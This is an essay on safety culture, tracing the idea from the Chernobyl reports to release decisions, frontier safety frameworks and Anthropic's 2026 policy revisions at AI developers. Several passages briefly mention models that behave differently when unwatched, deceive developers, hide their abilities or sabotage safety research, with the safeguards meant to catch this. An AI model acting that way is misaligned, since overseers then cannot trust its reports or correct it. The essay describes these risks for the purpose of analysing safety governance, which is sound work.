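# Safety culture in technology companies: shared judgements about risk, uncertainty and who can stop a release

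## Where the idea of safety culture came from

Safety culture is the set of beliefs, expectations and habits about danger that members of an organisation share and act on. The term comes from the nuclear industry. Researchers have since applied it to aviation, railways, petrochemical plants and hospitals, and the same concerns now arise at technology companies, especially those that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Safety culture helps explain why two organisations with nearly the same rules can behave differently when a deadline is close and a test result looks odd. Their staff may differ on how much risk is acceptable, what to do when the evidence is unclear, and who may stop the work.

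### The Chernobyl reports

On 26 April 1986, staff at the fourth unit of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine ran an electrical test just before a routine shutdown. They wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after they cut off its steam could power essential equipment until the diesel generators started. During the preparations, the reactor's output fell too low. The operators could raise it to only 200 megawatts of heat, not the planned 700 to 1,000, but went ahead with the test. Power surged within seconds, and explosions destroyed the reactor.

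That August, Soviet engineers gave their account of the accident at a meeting in Vienna of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts who advise the agency's head, spent the following week turning that account into the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The report attributed the accident to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", which features of the reactor then amplified. The operators had pulled most of the control rods out of the core, switched off safety systems and run the reactor at a power level that, INSAG believed, the rules forbade. INSAG recommended giving one senior member of the operating staff complete authority over the plant's safety. It also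 wanted managers to supplement their formal procedures with a "nuclear safety culture". It did not define the phrase, but plainly meant something that even well-reviewed procedures could not supply by themselves.

The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), or INSAG-4, defined the term five years later. Under its definition, an organisation has a safety culture when its characteristics and attitudes, and those of the individuals in it, make the safety of nuclear plants an "overriding priority" and ensure that each safety problem gets as much attention as its significance calls for. The characteristics are structural, such as clear lines of authority, enough trained staff, and reviews by people outside the chain of command. The attitudes are habits of thought, such as asking what could go wrong before starting a task. INSAG wanted both, in the organisation and in each person, because good practices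 are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. "Overriding" means that safety comes before production targets and project schedules when they conflict.

The hard part of the definition is giving each problem attention in proportion to its significance. Staff must first judge how serious a problem is, and early on they often cannot tell. INSAG also expected everyone in the industry to read its description and reply, "But this is what we do already", so it attached a long list of questions that organisations could use to examine themselves. The IAEA's 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, widens the definition from nuclear plants to protection and safety in general but is otherwise almost the same.

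INSAG then had to revise its account of the accident itself. Two Soviet commissions had produced evidence that was missing from the Vienna presentation, and in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, the panel gave more weight to the reactor's design. In the state the operators had brought the reactor to, more steam in the core raised the power, which made more steam. When the control rods dropped from their highest position, their lower sections first pushed water out of the bottom of the core and raised the power there. The emergency stop may therefore have triggered the accident, although INSAG allowed that nobody might ever know for certain. Some of the "violations" reported in 1986 had also broken no rule. For example, there had been no ban on running the reactor below 700 megawatts. INSAG did not retract its first report, and it still faulted the operators, most severely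 for changing the test on the spot when the plant was in a very different condition from the one they had planned for.

In 1992 INSAG found a deficient safety culture in the Soviet organisations that designed, operated and regulated reactors, as well as in the control room. The panel had reached much the same diagnosis in 1986, when it held the operators chiefly responsible. A sceptic could object, with some justification, that a concept that still applies after such a large change in the facts can explain any accident after the event. The best answer is an episode described in INSAG-7. Engineers discovered the control-rod fault at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, in 1983, three years before the accident. The chief engineering organisation told every plant with the same type of reactor that it intended to restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods. It never did so, and the matter was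 apparently forgotten, because nobody was expected to see the remedy through.

### Three levels of culture

In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, the American organisational psychologist Edgar Schein (2010) divides a group's culture into three levels, according to how easily an observer can see them. The most visible level consists of artefacts, such as buildings, documents, organisation charts and the way people talk to one another. The second level consists of the beliefs and values that members profess. The least visible level consists of basic assumptions, which members take so much for granted that someone who does not hold them seems foreign or even crazy.

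At a company that makes a photo-sharing app, the checklist that engineers fill in before each launch is an artefact, and a line in the staff handbook that puts quality before speed is a stated value. The underlying assumption might be that engineers can repair any fault in next week's update. Nobody wrote that down, but it determines how carefully people fill in the checklist, and a newcomer who asks for another month of testing will get puzzled looks. The assumption is mostly right for a photo app, but it would work badly for a company whose product could help someone build a weapon before the update arrived.

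An organisation's stated values can differ from the assumptions its staff work by. Schein's example from the technology industry is Hewlett-Packard, which promised consensus and teamwork in its celebrated "HP Way", while engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead. He also warned against inferring assumptions from artefacts. The Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, but the Egyptian ones were tombs and the Mayan ones were both tombs and temples. An AI developer's published safety policy is also an artefact. It sets out stated values, but on its own it is weak evidence of what staff take for granted just before a launch.

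### Climate and schemas

Safety climate is a related concept that predates safety culture. Judge, Mosher and Simpson, in *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate*, trace its first formal definition to Dov Zohar's 1980 study of 20 Israeli factories. Zohar defined climate as a summary of the "molar perceptions" that employees share about their work environment, meaning their overall impressions rather than their opinions about one machine or one supervisor. Managers at the time tended to blame workers for poor safety, and according to *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*, Zohar shifted the argument towards what management could improve.

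Many writers use "safety culture" and "safety climate" interchangeably, and scholars still dispute how the two relate. *Conceptualizing the Contextual Dynamics of Safety Climate and Safety Culture Research* describes a view that treats climate as one component of safety culture. Schein sees climate as a product of a culture's underlying assumptions and so counts it among the artefacts. A workable distinction is that culture is what people share and act on, while climate is what they say at a given time, usually in a survey, about how much safety counts where they work. Climate can change faster than culture. A week after a serious security breach, staff may report that management cares a great deal about safety, but six months later they may be approving launches as they did before the breach.

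In psychology, a schema is a mental pattern, built up from experience, that lets a person make sense of a situation without working it out from scratch. Someone whose office tests its fire alarm every Tuesday at eleven will keep typing when it rings then. The schema saves effort and is nearly always right, but it would be dangerous if a real fire set off the alarm at that time.

When colleagues hold the same schema, they read an unclear event in the same way and expect one another to do so. Schein called such a set of common assumptions a "mental map", and noted that people are most comfortable among others who share theirs. Nick Pidgeon came close to equating safety culture with this kind of shared understanding, through which people make sense of hazards. His definition appears in *What is safety culture?*, a guide from RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body. When an automated test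 fails once and passes on the second run, two software teams may respond differently without any discussion. One carries on because everybody knows that the test is unreliable, while the other treats the first failure as real until somebody has explained it.

### How an AI developer decides on a release

At an AI developer, such habits matter most in a release decision, the choice to make a system available to the public, selected customers or the company's own staff. Details vary by company, but as of late 2026 a large developer usually trains and tests the system, compares the results with its own safety policy, reviews them, signs off on the launch and then publishes a safety report.

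The model first learns from a very large body of text, code and other material. The company then trains it further to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse some requests. Training produces usable intermediate versions, so testing can start before training ends.

Capability tests measure the most dangerous things the model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Testers have to draw out the model's full ability, because careless instructions or missing tools can make a capable model look harmless. Safety tests measure whether the protections work. They check whether the model refuses what it should, whether filters catch what it lets through, and whether it stays within its instructions when nobody is watching closely.

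The company then compares the results with its frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The first such framework appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. All twelve companies described safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which new protections become necessary. Nine gave conditions for halting a deployment and eight for halting development, but only seven committed to drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests. At least one company, Anthropic, has since replaced the version METR examined. Frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large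 frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could have done with the tools of 2021. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" level, where a model might for instance enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, it requires safeguards during development as well. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores instead, while Microsoft prefers qualitative levels because the science of assessing these risks is still young. A score is easier to check than a qualitative level, but someone still has to judge whether the test measured the right thing, just as someone at OpenAI has to decide what counts as "meaningful"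 help and whether a risk has been "sufficiently" minimized.

People argue over those judgements during internal review. Reviewers, ideally from outside the team that built the model, read the results and may ask for more tests or stronger safeguards. Someone with authority then approves the launch, limits it to certain customers, postpones it or refuses it. Companies differ over which executives, committees or directors can block a launch. The company usually publishes a safety report with the launch, often called a "system card", which describes the tests, the results and the safeguards. Outside readers see the finished argument but little of the disagreement that went into it.

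An internal release often comes before the public launch, although this sequence makes the launch look like the moment of decision. A developer's own staff may use a new model for weeks or months before any customer does, to write code, run experiments or help build the next model. The model may have access to valuable systems inside the company, and it may be in use before the tests are complete and before any safety report exists. A policy that concentrates on public deployment can miss this period. OpenAI's rule for Critical models covers it because the rule applies regardless of deployment plans.

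The people involved in a release decision want different things from it, partly because of their jobs. Researchers who trained the model generally want to see it in use, and they often know its oddities better than anyone. Product teams must consider customers, dates and competitors. For them a three-week delay is a definite loss, while the harm it might prevent is usually hypothetical. Safety teams want time to finish their tests and gather evidence they would be willing to defend afterwards, but they also work for a company that needs revenue, and many of them want the launch to succeed. Executives answer to investors, regulators and their own staff, and want a decision they can defend to all of them. The board wants assurance that the company is not taking a risk that could ruin it or injure the public, but directors mostly depend on summaries executives prepare.

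Suppose a model gives real help with a dangerous laboratory procedure in two trials out of fifty. A product manager may think the result belongs in a footnote to the safety report, while a safety engineer may want to run five hundred more trials. If they share a way of interpreting such results, they will agree quickly, whether or not they are right. Otherwise, the decision goes to whoever approves the release, who may have an hour to spend on it.

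## What makes a culture shared, and how it differs from written policy

A safety schema is the common mental pattern through which people interpret danger. It is shared when staff who face the same unclear case (1) reach similar answers separately, (2) expect colleagues and leaders to reach them too, and (3) expect others to back them if they act on those answers. The answers concern how much risk is acceptable, what to do while the evidence is unclear, and who may stop the work. Colleagues can also agree about a test result by luck, or because the most senior person spoke first, but nobody can predict from that kind of agreement what they will do next time.

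Suppose ten employees write down, without conferring, what the company should do about the model that gave real help with a dangerous laboratory procedure in two out of fifty trials, and nine of them write "run more trials". Each then guesses how many of the others wrote the same, and most guess eight or nine, so their expectations of one another are about right. Finally, each writes down what would happen to an engineer who held up the launch to run those trials. If most answer that her manager would grumble and then support her, the schema is shared in the full sense, but a company can easily pass one of these three tests and fail the other two.

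Describing a shared culture in terms of similar answers and mutual expectation is a way of organising a scattered literature, and no standard definition takes this form. Bisbey, Kilcullen and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Culture: An Integration of Existing Models*, listed nine common definitions and found that none was generally accepted. Several of the nine support the idea of similar answers. Cox and Cox (1991), for example, referred to the attitudes, beliefs, perceptions and values that employees share. Uttal (1983) came closer to mutual expectation by including shared values and beliefs that help to produce norms of behaviour, since a norm lasts only while people expect one another to keep it.

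The nine definitions contain little about backing, which regulators and later critics address. According to the list in ISHN's *Traits of a positive safety culture*, the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects staff to feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. This expectation covers speaking up but not stopping anything. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies the lessons of industrial disasters to AI, argues that a culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but that the override holds only if the organisation has already decided to take a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

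The three answers also have uneven support. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University described safety as a social construct of agreed levels of acceptable risk. On uncertainty, the NRC expects nuclear staff not to proceed in uncertain or unexpected circumstances. Authority to halt is the least developed of the three. In 1986, INSAG wanted one senior operator to have complete authority over a plant's safety, but its 1991 definition does not mention who may stop what.

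### Why the text is not enough

The case for studying culture depends largely on the argument that a written policy cannot fully answer questions about risk, uncertainty and who can stop a release.

Premise 1: No policy settles every case.

When a written policy doesn't cover a situation, can be read in two ways, or is burdensome to follow, people act on what they expect others to accept.

Premise 3: Those expectations can differ between companies that have the same text.

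Conclusion: The text alone does not fix how a company behaves.

No policy settles every case, because the people who write policies cannot foresee every case. In *Taming Prometheus*, the sociologist Susan Silbey (2009) describes the Davis-Besse nuclear station in Ohio, where by 2002 leaks had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel in the reactor vessel's head, leaving only a stainless-steel liner three-sixteenths of an inch thick. The industry had known about such leaks since 1990, but no engineer had considered that the deposits they left could eat into the vessel. Even a catch-all rule such as "when in doubt, stop" depends on staff noticing that they are in doubt. A team that ignores a failed test because everyone considers the test unreliable feels no doubt, so the rule does not stop them.

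The claim that people fall back on what others will accept is weaker. It describes a tendency, since people also act from conscience, professional training, habit and fear of prosecution, and occasionally someone halts a project fully expecting everyone to be furious. There is good evidence for one part of the claim, which is that written safeguards give way when following them becomes burdensome. American nuclear planning relied on at least two people deciding independently before anyone could detonate a weapon. Yet during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, as Silbey recounts from Scott Sagan's archival research, aircraft took off with armed weapons that a single pilot could have set off. A more everyday example is airline pilots who continue unstable landings despite a written rule. Neither example proves that the people involved were guided by what they thought colleagues would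 tolerate. That inference rests on the more modest observation that workers everywhere interpret rules and invent work-arounds, and that a work-around colleagues would report does not last long.

The ideal evidence that expectations can differ under the same policy would be two companies with identical written policies and different conduct, but nobody seems to have found such a pair. The nearest substitutes are sites under one owner or one regulator. The oil company BP surveyed and interviewed staff at five plants and found that views of safety varied considerably between and within plants. Mathilde Bourrier compared two American nuclear plants and found that they pursued reliability with quite different ways of coordinating workers and dividing tasks. These are not clean tests, because plants also differ in equipment and history, and BP measured attitudes, not decisions. They are still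 enough to support the premise, which is only that expectations can differ.

A policy that specifies a number and names a person leaves much less room for interpretation than one that asks for risks to be "sufficiently" reduced, and staff who have read a clear rule will probably expect one another to follow it. But anyone who grades a company's published framework is assessing only the text, and still has to find out how people at the company interpret it.

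### Four hard cases

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, the company and a watchdog group interpreted its detailed safety policy differently. According to the system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The watchdog group, the Midas Project, then claimed that a High rating also required special safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have launched without them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability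 to work independently for extended periods, which the company believed the model lacked.

OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the system card, so its reading of the rule appeared in the same document that announced the launch. That reading depends on measuring long-range autonomy, and Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical newsletter article, adds that OpenAI admits it has no robust way to do this. In July, after a further incident, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reported new doubts about OpenAI's compliance with the same safeguard.

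Informed readers could therefore interpret the same text in two ways, but this does not show that OpenAI's staff disagreed. The public record does not show whether everyone involved in the launch had always understood the rule in the narrower sense or settled on that sense only when the launch required it. In the first case, they had a shared schema and a badly drafted policy; in the second, they had neither a shared schema nor a clear policy.

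The opposite case is a small team with no policy and a common view. Imagine six people who make software that calculates drug doses for hospitals. They have worked together for years and once nearly shipped an error that would have multiplied a child's dose by ten. Since then, any of them can hold a release by saying "I don't like this one", and nobody asks for a reason until the next morning. They meet all three conditions without a written policy. Their arrangement is safer than many long manuals, but it has weaknesses. A hospital cannot inspect it, and a new colleague who wasn't there for the near miss may mistake the phrase for a complaint. Kroll and colleagues also point out that software teams keep excellent records of code changes but at best patchy records of the reasons for them, so investigators may be unable to trace how a system became dangerous.

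A company whose staff all share a reckless view also meets the definition. They separately reach similar decisions to ship, expect the same of colleagues and correctly expect support. A definition that admitted only good cultures could not help explain bad outcomes. The Challenger launch is a famous case of a shared but mistaken view, and Silicon Valley Bank is a less familiar one. As Kroll and colleagues tell it, the bank's risk department ran a stress test, a simulation of bad conditions, and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The department, whose job was to warn of such risks, responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Some people in the department may have had private misgivings that the published account would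 not reveal.

Social psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most members of a group privately reject a view but believe that most of the others hold it. Suppose that fourteen people on a team of twenty want to delay a launch. Each would speak up if she expected five colleagues to support her, but each guesses that only three share her worry. All fourteen keep quiet, and each takes her colleagues' apparent calm as proof that she guessed right. The launch goes ahead even though most of the team wanted to delay it. The fourteen reached similar judgements separately, but they don't know that they agree and so don't expect backing, which means that a written right to object would probably go unused.

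It is hard to say how often this happens at technology companies, but the conditions for it are common. At the National Academies workshop, Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School listed reasons people keep safety concerns to themselves: oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. Silence is therefore a poor guide to what people think.

Unlike recklessness, pluralistic ignorance can be remedied without changing anyone's mind about the launch. People only have to learn what their colleagues already think. An anonymous poll before the meeting could show them. So might a "premortem", in which a team assumes that its project has failed and lists the reasons, which makes it respectable to voice a doubt. Appointing a devil's advocate is less promising. Kroll and colleagues note that experiments have found limited effects when the dissent is not authentic or looks like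 a procedural exercise. An assigned objection gives people with private doubts no evidence that anyone else shares them.

### Objections

A more general form of the sceptic's complaint about the two Chernobyl reports is that investigators infer a bad culture from an accident and then use that culture to explain the accident. Bisbey and colleagues give the example of a hospital where many patients die and nobody reports errors. Saying that it has a poor safety culture adds no information beyond the deaths and missing reports, and does not help the hospital decide what to change. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2014), in *Setting culture apart*, argue that researchers who narrow culture to "safety culture" risk losing the rigour that made the concept useful to sociologists and anthropologists.

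The problem also affects research on "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which manage dangerous work with few accidents. Silbey writes that when organisations with the recommended features still had accidents, researchers either blamed poor management or changed the criteria of success. The theory explains little if researchers can defend it in these ways.

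The complaint about circularity can be answered in principle by finding out what people expect before anything goes wrong. If staff separately say in March what they expect, and a launch in June contradicts their answers, then either the account of their culture was wrong or something overrode the culture. But outsiders almost never have such answers from staff at an AI developer, and most public diagnoses of these companies' cultures come after an embarrassment.

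Silbey's own critique is more political. She argues that societies used to control industrial danger through regulation, insurance, lawsuits and trade unions, which spread the costs of accidents and gave powerful institutions a reason to prevent them. Talk of safety culture spread as governments weakened those arrangements. She counted more than 2,250 articles that referred to safety culture between 2000 and 2007, against 570 in the decade before. In her view, this talk focuses on the attitudes of individuals, often the workers with the least authority, and leaves out power, conflicting interests and inequality.

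Her main example is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP named worker fatigue as a root cause. An independent panel attributed the fatigue to management's policy of meeting production targets through routine overtime instead of hiring more people. BP had also judged its safety largely by its figures for individual injuries, such as those from slips and falls. Those figures were improving, so BP wrongly believed it was dealing with the dangers in the design and running of the plant.

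The historical part of this critique is suggestive, but Silbey claims only an affinity between the two trends, not that one caused the other. The term's history fits her account awkwardly, because an intergovernmental agency formally introduced it after an accident at a state-run Soviet reactor. The point about power is much stronger. A definition that covers who may halt the work, and whether anyone will support them, does at least include power. But staff who expect no support may be right. If the chief executive removes people who delay launches, a workshop on speaking up would only make their expectations less accurate. As Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society told the National Academies workshop, power can determine how much risk is acceptable and who bears it. Any account of a company's culture should therefore cover who gains from a launch and who can dismiss whom.

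Organisations also contain several subcultures, so a company of five thousand people may have no single culture. Sagan found that rivalries between and within the American armed services led them to hide information about near misses with nuclear weapons. At an AI developer, the researchers, the sales staff and the safety team may each share a schema within their own group, and the three schemas may conflict. Any claim that a culture is shared therefore has to name the group that shares it. For a release decision, the relevant group is the people who pass the work to one another to test, review and sign off.

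A safety team and a product team can share a culture without agreeing about everything. Silbey suggests that competing interests and rival centres of power can make technology safer, since each has a reason to watch the others. A safety team that always shared the product team's view of acceptable risk would add little. But the two teams do need a shared understanding of what happens when they disagree, above all whose objection stops the launch. Without it, whoever has more stamina or a better relationship with the chief executive wins what should be a healthy disagreement.

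In a 1989 passage quoted by Le Coze (2019) in *How safety culture can make us think*, Barry Turner and colleagues hoped to learn how managers could change and improve existing safety cultures. Reason (1998) was more cautious, arguing in *Achieving a safe culture* that a safety culture grows slowly out of an organisation's circumstances and history, the kind of leaders it has and the morale of its staff. Kroll and colleagues take up Silbey's warning that engineers tend to treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. In their view, culture shapes which safety actions seem possible and legitimate, but does not carry them out. Documents, audits and official critics can become rituals if nobody has to act on what they reveal.

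Yet Kroll and colleagues also recommend practices, and they report that some kinds of team training improve safety substantially by helping people to overcome rank and rigid roles. Their best example comes from site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. A team and its managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. A target of 99.9 per cent availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once a service has used up its budget, engineers can delay new features without having to argue for the delay each time. Leaders can usually override the limit, but the override is deliberately burdensome and they must hold a review afterwards.

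The dispute is partly about the word "engineer". Managers cannot order people to believe that a colleague who stops a launch will keep her job. They can give people a reason to believe it by committing in advance to treat certain concerns as decisive, and keeping that commitment even when that is difficult. Kroll and colleagues think people can be allowed to raise concerns without this prior agreement, but need it to prevent the harm. The error budget has an advantage that other safety limits may lack, because outages lose the company money and customers. Kroll and colleagues conclude that when safety conflicts with both the short-term and long-term interests of a company, the pressure has to come from outside.

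One objection is that enforced rules could make a shared culture unnecessary, and history partly supports this. Insurers who wanted to reduce their losses from fire formed the first fire departments and set up a laboratory to test electrical appliances, and none of this required factory owners to have the right attitudes. A rule works well without shared beliefs when a breach is easy to see and the penalty is certain.

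Few decisions about AI releases are like that yet. California's law obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks, and the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking that law over GPT-5.3-Codex. To judge the accusation, a regulator would have to decide what "in conjunction with" meant, so the problem of interpretation would pass from the company to the regulator. Inspectors also have their own habits. American safety officials found Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, in good working order. After an accident there in 1985, eight months after the disaster at the company's plant in Bhopal, the same agency cited hundreds of longstanding violations and called it "an accident waiting to happen". Enforcement is most effective when it changes what people inside a company expect. An engineer who knows that a regulator will fine her employer for an unsafe launch has better grounds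 for thinking that her manager will back her when she asks for another week.

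## Agreeing on how much risk is acceptable, and how the limit drifts

Regulators in some older industries tell companies how much risk is too much, and a few use numbers. Since 1974, British law has required employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call this rule ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, divided risks into three bands. A yearly chance of death above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally intolerable whatever the benefits. Below about 1 in a million, the regulator does not usually press for further reductions. In between, employers must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

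Suppose a factory has 100 workers, and a machine gives each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of being killed. That comes to one expected death a century. A guard that halves the risk for twenty years would prevent a tenth of a death on average, so if preventing a death is worth £2 million, the guard is worth £200,000. The factory must buy the guard if it costs £50,000, and probably even if it costs £300,000, because the rule gives safety more weight than cost. It could refuse if the guard cost £5 million.

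The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead based its 1986 safety goals on a comparison with the dangers people already live with. For an average person living near a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of sudden death from all other accidents. A second goal applies the same percentage to deaths from cancer. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000, so the first goal works out at roughly 5 in 10 million a year. The goals guide the regulator, and a plant does not automatically lose its licence by missing one.

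Engineers have to estimate such risks with models, and someone who wants a particular answer can adjust the assumptions until the model gives it. But stating a number helps colleagues see that they disagree. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, found such a disagreement at NASA. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. Feynman pointed out that if management's figure were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

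The gap between two such standards matters more each time an organisation takes the risk. If every release has the same independent chance *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over forty releases, a 0.5 per cent chance per release gives 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 per cent, while a 0.1 per cent chance gives about 4 per cent. Two reviewers with those two estimates could both call a release "very unlikely to go wrong" and approve all forty without discovering that one of them was accepting more than four times the risk.

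If five companies each make eight of the forty releases, at a risk of 0.5 per cent per release, each company's own products carry a risk of about 4 per cent, while the public still faces 18 per cent. This calculation is too simple for AI, because the risks are neither constant nor independent. Successive models tend to be more capable, and a weakness in one model's safeguards may recur in the next. The calculation still shows why staff need to agree whether their limit applies to one launch, a year of launches or the whole industry.

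### Thresholds in place of probabilities

AI developers mostly state their limits as capability thresholds rather than probabilities. In the policies that METR compared, several companies base their biological weapons thresholds on how much a model could help a similar kind of person. Anthropic and Microsoft both mention someone with a scientific or technical education, and OpenAI's "novice" has a basic relevant technical background. The companies describe the amount of help only with adjectives such as "significant" and "meaningful".

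Some thresholds contain numbers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A doubling of the pace of AI progress also counts if AI plausibly contributed much of it and the trend seems likely to speed up further. In Anthropic's example, if the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubling would mean 81-fold growth, or two years' growth in one. These figures measure ability and speed, so estimating the chance of disaster from them requires further assumptions.

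There are good reasons to work this way. The British regulator can count deaths involving machinery, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and the harm from a model also depends on who tries to misuse it. Testers can at least check whether a model helps a student through a laboratory procedure. The drawback is that people can agree when to add a safeguard without knowing how much risk will remain or whether it is acceptable. Engineers at a chemical works, for example, could follow a rule that any tank holding more than fifty tonnes of chlorine needs a second wall, and still not know how often a tank with two walls leaks or whether the town next door should accept that risk.

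Regulation does not yet force companies to say how much risk is acceptable. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, are asked to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities. They "may" add estimates of risk, so a company can comply without publishing an estimate.

A threshold for "more help" also needs a baseline to measure that help against. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to the best models of 2023. These baselines are fixed, but Meta bases its thresholds on whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already offers the same help, Meta's model arguably no longer uniquely enables the scenario, so the amount of danger that counts as acceptable can rise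 as rivals release more dangerous models.

Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It commits to first confirming that the risks in the world have really changed, and to announcing the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

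The argument for such a provision is that withholding a dangerous capability protects few people once anyone can get it elsewhere. But two companies with the same provision could take turns relaxing their safeguards. If the first released a weakly protected model, the second could lower its safeguards to just above the first's level, and the first could then cite the changed risks to lower its own further. Public announcements would make this embarrassing, which may be enough to prevent it, but the company that wants to relax its safeguards also judges whether the conditions for doing so have been met.

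### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic used to have something closer to an upper limit on risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed from the start to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic never attached a probability to "acceptable". A footnote also allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

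Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally. The new policy also requires it to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets and not "hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months.

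Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in the post announcing the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the protections its old policy implied for later models might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible". It said it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

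An executive put the argument about rivals more bluntly to TIME, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, the power to approve the outside experts who review risk reports. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel weapons, and version 3.4, in force since July 2026, narrowed the threshold for automated research. That threshold is not crossed if AI tools speed up research enormously but overall progress is only constant because other sources of progress are declining.

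Anthropic still has two binding promises to delay, and both depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make that argument and Anthropic cannot yet match their protection. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation that worries people most.

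Britain's ALARP rule ("as low as reasonably practicable") sets a ceiling on risk that benefits cannot normally justify exceeding, and below that ceiling it requires weighing costs against safety. Anthropic now undertakes to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, which resembles this weighing, but it no longer promises to observe a ceiling unilaterally.

Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but that breaking them officially showed more integrity than breaking them silently later. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, objected that Anthropic employees had never told them the policy held only if other companies adopted a similar one, and called the move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "of course massive". If staff had also understood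 the promise as unconditional, the revision changed the limit they expected one another to observe, but nobody outside the company knows how many of them had.

### Building what one calls dangerous

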